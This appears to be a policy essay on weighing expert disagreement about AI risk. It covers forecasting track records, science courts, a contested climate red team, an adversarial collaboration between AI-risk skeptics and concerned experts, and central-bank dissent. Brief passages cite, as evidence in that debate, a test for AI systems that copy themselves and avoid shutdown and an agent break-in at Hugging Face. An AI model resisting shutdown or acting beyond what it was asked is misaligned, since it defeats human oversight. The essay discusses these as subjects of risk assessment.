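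Even carefully written questions can mislead. In an early survey question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict how the panel itself would later describe the pace of AI progress, but at first reported the answers as the probability of each pace. The comments on *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected the error after readers pointed it out. The institute also asked when a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, but an official who wanted to know whether governments would intervene might well have counted it.

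Bengio's team used forecasts of this kind in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The executive summary gives no odds for a dramatic acceleration, but a later passage cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median apparently rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The team gave both groups' estimates instead of pooling them. The tournament gives an official some reason to lean towards the specialists' 20%, but neither group has a track record of forecasting feedback loops.

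### Todd's scoring and others

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, and sits on the LEAP panel. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

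| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
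| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 (Navier–Stokes) |

The first two forecasts were Todd's own, and he says they were higher than most. The last comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose forecasts were no more accurate than those researchers made in 2023. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

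Todd has an interest in the conclusion, because in March 2025 he had published an argument that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But he reports his own misses, and most of the outcomes are public numbers. He also acknowledges that his misses share a cause. Progress had sped up in 2024, nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend lasted, so everyone who had hedged was wrong on several questions.

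At least one group did not underestimate the technology much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who answered a survey by the website AI Digest. They were unusually worried about AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity test (they forecast 62% and the result was 82%) and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software (they forecast 88% and the result was 80.9%). They expected the leading companies' revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

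Within that group, forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, and if anything slightly less so. A forecaster can be good at predicting test scores and still think they are of little use for predicting when machines will replace people.

### Dated predictions by the people in the dispute

The same standard should apply to both camps. A prediction counts if it had a date or another clear way to be proved wrong, and an adviser gets no credit for being right "in spirit".

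In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still need radiologists, and Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job*, reports that Hinton admits his mistake. Software did become good at reading scans, but radiologists also do much other work, and Narayanan expects obstacles of this kind to slow AI down.

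LeCun said in January 2022 that no model trained on text alone, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Outsiders can judge only the answers, although he could reply that answering correctly is not the same as understanding. In 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use today's language models as the central part of an AI system. The five years have not passed, and there is little sign of that change yet.

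Gary Marcus predicted that AI agents would be heavily promoted in 2025 but remain unreliable, which was broadly right. He has also bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI will not manage eight of ten difficult tasks, such as making a Nobel-worthy discovery, by the end of 2027. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the recent breakthroughs in mathematics, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Flatly dismissing a forecast is also a forecast, so this should count as a miss for Marcus.

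Company leaders look worse in some other records than in Todd's. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions, five of which were settled by September. Only one of the five, that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, had come true. Besides Hinton's, the misses were Dario Amodei's forecast for AI-written code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. Altman had said only that they "may", so counting his forecast as a miss is harsh. The site also picks the predictions that got the most attention, which are probably less accurate than most.

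Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. In *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, Mowshowitz (2025) estimated that later that year AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put to use. In October 2026 Jacob Coxon testified that AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months, which works fairly well here for the laboratories but not for Musk. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an earlier article by Todd, points out that almost every year from 2015 to 2025 Musk promised fully self-driving cars within about a year.

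Daniel Kokotajlo has the most detailed record. *AI 2027*, the scenario he published with Eli Lifland and others in April 2025, has AI research automated and superintelligence built in the course of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. At a steady 75%, something the scenario places at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would take

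21 / 0.75 = 28 months

and happen in August 2027. Events at the end of 2027 would slip to December 2028.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their own forecasts, and the result depends on the method. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% instead of roughly 65%. But they published their figures, and some of their errors were too cautious. They expected the largest AI company to earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. A senator has good reason to take Kokotajlo's dates for automated AI research seriously, but the forecasting record does not yet cover the later and most dramatic part of the scenario.

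Forecasts of danger have a more mixed record than forecasts of capability. In early 2025 Brundage predicted that AI capable of causing hundreds of deaths or billions in damage would arrive that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on the forum LessWrong, judges this prediction probably false. But the forecasters in Epoch AI's study gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" in 2025, and it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

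### How much weight an official can give it

Scientists choose what to predict. LeCun has never put a date on his view that extinction is nothing to worry about, so no one can score it as wrong, and Bengio's warnings mostly depend on how companies train their models. An official who counts correct and incorrect forecasts will penalize the scientists who were willing to be specific. Asking every adviser the same short-range questions would be fairer.

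Even a perfect record on capabilities would bear on catastrophe only indirectly, through the speed of progress. LEAP's figures show by how much. Suppose an official considers just two cases, rapid progress with a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2100 and slow progress with a 2% risk. If rapid progress has a 25% chance, the overall risk is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

Suppose recent test scores were three times as likely if progress is going to be rapid as if it is not. The chance of rapid progress then rises to 50%, and the overall risk to 6%. This increase belongs in the calculation, but it comes entirely from the higher chance of rapid progress. The risk estimates of 2% without rapid progress and 10% with it are opinions that no past event has tested, and they are what Bengio and LeCun disagree about.

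AI systems may soon make it easy to forecast questions whose answers can be checked. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that nobody knows how well they do on unusual ones, such as what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy. A ministry could use them to predict next year's test scores, but it should be much more cautious about asking them to predict an AI takeover.

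Officials should give real weight to track record when judging claims about what models will do in the next year or two. They should start from the recent trend and make anyone who expects a sudden slowdown explain why it would come now. An adviser who has repeatedly called something impossible shortly before it happened should lose influence on that subject, however many prizes they have won. Cautious forecasters have done better on the wider economy, since most of them expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. The record so far should barely change an official's view of the two camps on takeover and extinction. Kokotajlo's forecast of automated AI research comes due at the end of 2028, and the next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030.

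## Red teams, science courts and joint work by opponents

Scientists' track records do little to settle disputes about AI takeover or extinction, so an official may want the two camps to test each other's arguments directly. Hearings seldom allow this. Adversarial review is any procedure in which people attack a conclusion before anyone relies on it. Its three main forms are red teams, science courts and joint work by opponents.

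| Form | Who attacks | Who judges | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science court | An advocate for each side | Scientists from neighboring fields | Findings on the disputed facts |
| Official red team | Critics whom a government appoints | The official who appointed them, unless the rules name someone else | A critique |
| Adversarial collaboration | Each side, with the other's consent | Both sides, using tests they chose in advance | A joint text |

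### Science courts

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran a research laboratory for the aerospace company Avco, proposed the idea of a science court in the journal *Science* in 1967. He had noticed that scientists who advised governments on large projects often wanted to build or stop them, and mixed what they knew with what they wanted. In 1976 a presidential task force under Kantrowitz published a plan for a trial run. Each side's advocate would list the factual claims its case depended on. Claims that the other side accepted would stand, and the advocates would argue over the rest in public and cross-examine each other. The judges would be scientists from neighboring fields, who could follow the evidence but had no stake in the outcome. They would publish findings on the facts but would not recommend policy.

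Minnesota nearly held such a court in 1977. Farmers in the west of the state were fighting a high-voltage power line, partly because they feared for their health, and Governor Rudy Perpich offered them a science court. The utilities wanted to confine it to health and safety. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether anyone needed the line and why it should cross their land. The two sides never agreed on terms, the utilities built the line, and protesters pulled down some of the towers.

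The closest thing to a working science court was a public board that the US Food and Drug Administration set up to hear a dispute about the safety of aspartame, an artificial sweetener. Its three independent scientists heard both sides in early 1980. They rejected the claim that aspartame was likely to cause brain damage, but advised against approval because animal tests had not ruled out brain tumors. This advice was clear enough to act on, but a new commissioner overruled it less than ten months later, in July 1981, relying partly on a newer Japanese study. Most later research has found no link to brain tumors, though that does not make the board wrong to have asked for more evidence.

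No government made science courts permanent. Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values as neatly as Kantrowitz hoped, since the choice of which factual question to examine can itself favor one side. In Minnesota, many people would have treated a finding that the line was safe as permission to build it, although safety was only one of the farmers' complaints. Science courts also need both sides' consent, and a side that expects to lose, or that gains from delay, has no reason to take part.

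A science court could still help with a narrow question about AI. Judges who knew computer security could read the logs of the Hugging Face break-in, question Yann LeCun and Chris Painter of METR, and decide whether the agents did only what people had asked. But Koçak and colleagues found that the two camps disagree more about forecasts than about current facts. A court can examine the reasons for a forecast, but it can't establish whether the forecast will come true.

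### From a proposed climate exercise to the working group of 2025

In April 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin, who had served in President Obama's Energy Department, proposed in *The Wall Street Journal* that climate science hold a "red team" exercise. A red team would write a critique of a published assessment, such as an IPCC summary. A blue team would rebut it, and the two would exchange further documents until they had little to add. A commission would moderate the exchange in public and hold hearings on the remaining disputes. Scott Pruitt, who then ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), took up the idea, but the White House blocked it. Many climate scientists had objected that peer review already served this purpose, and that two equal teams would make a lopsided question look evenly balanced.

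Eight years later Koonin got his red team, but there was no blue team. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, chose him for a Climate Working Group with the atmospheric scientists John Christy and Roy Spencer, the climatologist Judith Curry and the economist Ross McKitrick. The Guardian's *Trump team's contentious climate report makes a mockery of science* (2025) lists earlier statements in which each of the five played down the danger of climate change or criticized alarm about it. Wright's foreword to the group's report, which Curry (2025) reproduces, calls them "a diverse team of independent experts" and invites public comment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026), he picked them shortly after the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment. Those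 scientists had been the best placed to act as an official blue team.

The group's work was relevant to EPA's 2009 endangerment finding, which held that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for federal limits on car emissions, and the Trump administration wanted to repeal it. The group began in early April 2025 and finished its draft before the end of May, with a mission to "challenge the mainstream consensus", according to E&E News' *DOE reframes climate consensus as a debate*.

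Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from e-mails that a court forced the department to release. The Environmental Defense Fund (2026), which had sued to get them, quotes many in a filing to EPA. In one, Travis Fisher, the political appointee who organized the work, gave the five an "exact charge" to update the science relevant to EPA's endangerment decision. Their deadline moved from 30 April to 28 May as the department negotiated with EPA. They met at least 18 times, always in private.

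The Environmental Defense Fund chose these e-mails to make a case, but some of them favor the authors. Fisher promised to preserve every word they wrote, and several authors wanted to publish early so that the report would look separate from EPA's plans. One member hoped to raise "reasonable scientific doubt" about the 2009 finding, but wrote that if a vote or a count of publications decided the matter, "we lose the science argument".

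Eight Energy Department scientists had one business day to review the draft internally, and the authors had about 48 hours to respond. Waldman (2026), in *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*, reports that one reviewer called it "misleading" to describe how carbon dioxide helps plants grow without mentioning the drawbacks. Fisher told the authors he had a hunch that most comments would be rejected. McKitrick says the authors went through every comment carefully and revised the draft. They could make only limited changes, because EPA was already citing the May version by page number and Fisher asked them not to move anything to a different page.

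The department released the 141-page report on 29 July 2025, the same day EPA proposed to repeal the finding. EPA's proposal cited the report at least 16 times.

### The critics' reply, the lawsuit and the final rule

More than 85 climate scientists then organized their own blue team and produced over 400 pages of criticism in about a month. In their summary, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, Dessler and Kopp (2025) write that the evidence of danger had grown stronger since 2009 and that the five authors had failed to represent it adequately. In September, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the federal government, reached the same conclusion about the evidence, calling the harm from greenhouse gases "beyond scientific dispute" (E&E News, *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA*).

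Curry had described the July report as a first step. The group would then answer public comments and write a longer version, but the department disbanded it in September before it could do so. On 12 August the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists had sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs the balance and openness of such panels. The government argued that the group was exempt because its members merely exchanged information with an official. Judge William Young rejected this on 17 September, writing that to call the report a mere review of the literature "borders on sophistry".

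In December the government stopped contesting the violation, and Young ordered it to release the group's records. In his final judgment, on 30 January 2026, he declared that the Act had applied to the group all along. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he found that disclosure had remedied the harm of withholding the records. He also dismissed EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the Act.

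EPA repealed the endangerment finding two weeks later without using the report. In a footnote to the final rule, EPA (2026) wrote that it was not relying on either version "for any aspect of this final action", partly because of concerns that commenters had raised. It argued instead that the Clean Air Act had never given it the authority to regulate greenhouse gases. It also used ordinary climate modeling, which the working group had criticized, to estimate that ending all emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by only about 0.037°C by 2100. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, describe the National Academies' report as the most powerful criticism that EPA had received. Court challenges to the repeal were still pending that spring, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group.

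The working group does badly on all three tests. The most authoritative reviewers judged its account of the science inaccurate, the agency it was meant to help stopped using its report, and the department that created it closed it after five months. The critics won the argument about the report but did not change the decision, because EPA had a second justification that did not depend on science. Refuting a red team therefore does not necessarily remove the reason for a policy.

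### What makes a red team more than an advocate

Koonin's own proposal from 2017 is a good standard for judging the group he later joined.

| Feature | 2017 proposal | 2025 working group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | A published assessment | The consensus in general; the group wrote an assessment of its own |
| Reply | A blue team answers over several rounds | Eight internal reviewers comment within one business day |
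| Referee | A commission | The energy secretary |
| Access | Public throughout | At least 18 private meetings |

The five authors' strong opinions were the smallest problem. A red team is supposed to attack, and people who already doubt a conclusion often search hardest for its faults. Bias does much less damage if the people under attack can answer in public and a third party decides who was right. In 2025 the official who chose the critics and received their report had already attacked the regulations that depended on the finding.

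Spencer defended the group by pointing out that governments use IPCC reports in the same way. He is right that official use does not turn a report into advocacy. But the IPCC answers its reviewers in writing and serves governments that want different things, while the working group had one client with a known preference.

If the five would have criticized the consensus whether or not it was sound, then by Goldman's reasoning the fact that they criticized it is almost no evidence against it. Their arguments could still be right, but readers have to check each one, which most ministers can't do.

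A government that distrusts Yoshua Bengio's safety report could learn something by appointing Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus to attack it. For that to work, Bengio's writers would need time to reply, the government would have to publish both texts, and someone other than the minister would have to referee. The Covid-19 Inquiry wanted red teams to examine plans regularly, so they would often report before any minister urgently needed a particular answer. Banking supervisors expect critics to have enough standing to force changes, and call this "effective challenge".

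### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance on what evidence would count and then look for it together. The Forecasting Research Institute organized one on AI in April and May 2023 because hardly any participants in its persuasion tournament the year before had changed their minds. Some readers thought the superforecasters in the tournament had not understood the arguments for worrying about AI.

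For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

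Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Each summarized the other's view, and together they looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger dispute. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants made quick forecasts of about ten minutes each on 33 of them, and longer forecasts on four. For each crux, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes by 2030, and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it was. The organizers defined a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years.

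| Group | Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end | Range at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, every skeptic was still less worried than every member of the concerned group. The groups had converged slightly, and much of that was due to the news. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to the recent release of GPT-4.

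Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, each group described the other's case much as the other group did. This is evidence against Severin Field's explanation that people dismiss AI risk because they don't know the ideas behind it. The skeptics had read the standard arguments and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere, and they still put the risk more than 100 times lower than the concerned group did.

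### How little the cruxes explained

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

This small number is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let U be the catastrophe and C the crux. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the two estimates that he or she might hold after learning the answer:

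P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

A skeptic who puts the chance of the catastrophe at 0.1%, but would raise it to 1% if event C happened, can give C a chance of at most 10%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. People who are very sure of something must expect to stay sure, so no question will look like a strong crux to them in advance. An unlikely event could still change their minds a great deal if it happened.

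In an illustration by Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried participant starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring result that would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If that result does not come, the estimate has to rise to 29.7%.

Different evidence would also have changed each group's views. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were about alignment research, while the skeptics cared most about new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways in the real world. AI's near-term effect on the economy and most measures of its capabilities would not have changed either group's views much.

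### What they still disagreed about

Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with the skeptics giving this a median probability of 90% and the concerned group 88%. They also gave similar chances, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years.

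The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

These differences reflected two ways of thinking about an unprecedented event. The skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on their continents, and gave theory more weight. Collecting more data about AI will not easily settle which starting point is better.

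One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. That could be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably seen new evidence, but it also means that opinions within each group are not independent.

The sample was small, and the organizers chose people partly for being good at working with others, so the results don't show how LeCun and Bengio would behave after 80 hours together. The forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, though most of the shorter questions come due by 2030. A minister can already use the finding that many skeptics considered their own low estimates worryingly high. One skeptic thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

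### Common ground between two opposed forecasts

A second attempt involved better-known opponents. Daniel Kokotajlo's group wrote *AI 2027*, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, attended a two-day workshop at a Georgetown University research center. They and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, looked for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none.

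Carlini then drafted a statement that both sides revised until they could sign it. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November, lists eleven points of agreement. Several concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides think AI will behave like a normal technology before strong AGI, and that things would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within a decade. They expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but would not be surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight in 2029.

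They also agree on many policies. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They want governments to build their own expertise and watch for any company secretly using AI to improve AI very fast. They would not give today's systems autonomous control of critical infrastructure. A legislator could support all this without deciding which side is right, and California had already put several of these ideas into SB 53.

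The two groups still disagree about how AI would reach strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace, and they expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research, and in late 2025 their median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. They also disagree about safety. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's group disputes the claim that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without first aligning them.

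Agreement between opponents does not guarantee accuracy. The signatories thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Ten months after they published, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Whether mathematics is science and how independently the system worked are debatable, but the forecast already looks too cautious. The statement has also not faced political pressure, since no government commissioned it and any government can ignore it. Its best protection is that politicians can't easily dismiss it as the work of one camp.

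### When nobody changes their mind

Eight weeks of argument left the two numbers almost unchanged, which might disappoint a minister who had paid for it. Opponents in other fields rarely convert each other either. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About a third said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about a quarter said nobody had, and the rest gave more complicated answers. One remarked that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". The survey probably makes the method look better than it is, because it reached only people who had finished or nearly finished a project, and Philip Tetlock also worked on the AI study.

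Still, the minister now knows which evidence is unlikely to help decide between the two sides. If both expect AI to reach the top of most benchmarks, a model that does so is weak evidence for either side. The same goes for much of the economic data of the next few years. A ministry may need those figures for other reasons, but it should not delay a decision about extinction risk in the hope that they will settle the argument.

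The minister has also learned what evidence might change each group's views. The skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would move them where theory had not, and the concerned group said that years of progress without such behavior would reassure them. The break-in at Hugging Face was roughly this kind of demonstration, though it may not meet the exact terms of the crux about copying and shutdown. The institute could ask the same 22 people for their estimates again, which would cost very little and show whether the skeptics respond to such evidence as they said they would.

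## Recorded votes and required challenge in finance

Red teams and adversarial collaborations are usually one-off projects, and the critics have no say in what happens next. Finance makes disagreement routine in two ways. Central banks set interest rates by a vote of named experts and publish who was outvoted. Bank supervisors have long wanted a bank's mathematical models to be checked by independent experts who have enough authority to get them changed.

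### How two central banks vote

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has nine members. Five are Bank officials, and the finance minister appoints the other four from outside the Bank. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) in the United States has twelve voting members. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) and the president of its New York bank always vote, and the eleven other regional bank presidents take turns filling the remaining four seats. Both committees normally meet eight times a year.

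| | Bank of England | Federal Reserve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published with the decision | Every vote, with each member's reasons | Every vote, with what each dissenter wanted |
| Minutes | Same day | Three weeks later, mostly without names |
| Individual forecasts of interest rates | None | Four times a year, anonymous |
| Full transcripts | After eight years | After five years |
| Accountability to the legislature | Members testify and file written reports | The chair testifies twice a year |

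Outsiders can learn more from the votes than from the decision. The MPC held its rate at 3.75% from February to July 2026, but the votes show that it went from nearly cutting the rate to seriously considering an increase. The February vote was 5–4, and Davis (2026), in *BoE Review*, notes that two deputy governors were among those who wanted an immediate cut. By April the vote was 8–1, and the one dissenter, chief economist Huw Pill, wanted a rise, as Peel Hunt had expected in *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026). In July three members voted for 4%, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026).

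Members also have to defend their own votes. In her *Annual Report to the Treasury Select Committee* (2026), Megan Greene, one of the outsiders, explains that she had worried more about persistent inflation than about weak demand. Eleven days later, she and three colleagues answered questions from members of Parliament (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). No AI panel described so far makes each member account for a year of judgments in this way.

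### Whether dissents are informative

The economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen studied the MPC's early years and published her results in 2004. She compared the average rate that members had voted for with the rate the committee chose. For the vote of July 2026, the difference is

(3 × 0.25) / 9 ≈ 0.08 percentage points.

She found that a positive difference made a later rise more likely, and a negative difference made a later cut more likely. Roman Horváth, Kateřina Šmídková and Jan Zápal later found that votes helped to predict policy in five countries, including Britain. Their theoretical model requires members to judge fairly independently. If everyone defers to the chair before voting, the votes show only the chair's view.

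In July 2026, for example, three Fed members dissented and voted to raise the rate. *Fed dissenters warn inflation could become entrenched without monetary policy tightening now* (Revell, 2026) reports their reasons. By October the Fed's target range was a quarter of a point higher. The increase doesn't show that the dissenters persuaded anyone, because the majority saw the same inflation figures and may have reacted to them later.

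There is less evidence that dissent improves decisions. Alan Blinder and John Morgan had Princeton students set the interest rate in a simulated economy. Groups of five did somewhat better than individuals and took no longer to decide. This result supports using a committee, but it is little evidence of the value of publishing who disagreed.

A recorded dissent can also be right without changing anything. In August 2008 the MPC kept its rate at 5% by seven votes to two. David Blanchflower wanted a cut because he thought Britain was entering a recession, while Timothy Besley wanted a rise because inflation was high. Blanchflower was right about the recession, and the Bank had cut its rate to 0.5% by the following March. But a minister reading the August votes would have seen one respected economist calling for a cut and another calling for a rise.

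### Conformity at the Fed

Official votes understate disagreement on the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, the FOMC. Ellen Meade used transcripts from Alan Greenspan's years as chair to compare what members said in meetings with how they voted. They disagreed with his proposed rate about 30% of the time, but voted against it only about 7.5% of the time.

Until 1993, most committee members believed that the Fed erased the tapes of their meetings. They then learned that it had kept transcripts, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay, which let researchers study how publicity affects debate. Meade and David Stasavage found that members afterward became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat analyzed the language of the same transcripts and found that less experienced members conformed more but also prepared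 better. They judged that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity.

Publishing votes and reasons therefore seems safer than publishing a full transcript. An AI panel could let its members argue in private, where they can abandon a bad idea without embarrassment, and still require each member to sign a short statement at the end.

How members get their jobs may also matter. Regional presidents are chosen by their own banks' boards and have dissented dozens of times since the mid-1990s. Governors are appointed by the US president and work alongside the chair, and they hardly ever dissented until recently. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) counts only two governors who did so between 1995 and 2024. In October 2026 Governor Lisa Cook, whom President Trump had been trying to fire, joined the Cleveland Fed's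 president, Beth Hammack, in voting for another interest rate rise. Governors serve for up to 14 years and a president can remove them only for cause, which gives them some protection if they vote against a president's wishes.

Other parts of the American system depend on the chair's goodwill. Kevin Warsh, who took over in May 2026, had called for a "good family fight". *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (Burns, 2026) reports that no chair since the 1970s had met so much opposition so early. But Warsh was the only one of 19 officials who declined to submit a forecast in June, according to KBRA's *In His First Meeting as Federal Reserve Chairman* (2026). By November he was reducing how often the committee votes on rates, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026). An AI panel that wanted to keep recording votes under a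 new chair would have to require it in its founding rules.

### Bernanke examines the Bank of England's errors

In May 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would be about 2% two years later. Inflation in May 2023 was 8.7%, after peaking at 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, to find out what was wrong with its forecasting, and he published his review in April 2024.

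Bernanke found that the Bank's errors were similar in size to those of other central banks and private forecasters. Much of the inflation came from energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, which few economists could have predicted. But he also found outdated software and serious weaknesses in the Bank's main economic model. Staff revised each forecast a little from the last one, which could make them slow to notice that the economy had changed. InvestingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake’s recommendations* (2024) lists his main proposals, which included overhauling or replacing the model and giving less prominence to the central forecast. He also wanted the Bank to drop its "fan charts", which showed uncertainty as widening bands of color, and publish scenarios for particular risks.

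Dojan's *Bank of England to embark on largest reform since gaining independence* describes the reform the Bank announced as its largest since 1997. In April 2026, when war in Iran made energy prices very hard to predict, the Bank published three scenarios and no single forecast. Members then used the scenarios to explain what would change their votes, which is close to the question Russell Alexander asked about swine flu in 1976. investingLive's *A slew of BOE officials are speaking* (2026) reports that Swati Dhingra saw no need for a rate rise in the moderate scenario, while Sarah Breeden thought a long conflict with widespread effects on prices would require quick action. By July the Bank was again publishing a central projection, alongside scenarios.

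It is too early to say whether the reforms have made the forecasts more accurate. Pill argues in *Evolving UK monetary policy in an evolving world* that work of this kind has "no clear stopping rule". Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions from people who follow the Bank closely, many of whom discussed questions Bernanke had left open. One was whether the staff should own the forecast instead of the committee. Staff ownership would let committee members say openly that they thought the forecast was wrong.

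Bernanke shared many assumptions with the people he reviewed, so he was not a hostile critic. Still, the Bank paid an outsider to examine a public failure, published the result and changed its procedures. Bodies that advise on AI could commission a similar review every few years, starting with the statements about capabilities that went out of date fastest.

### What effective challenge requires

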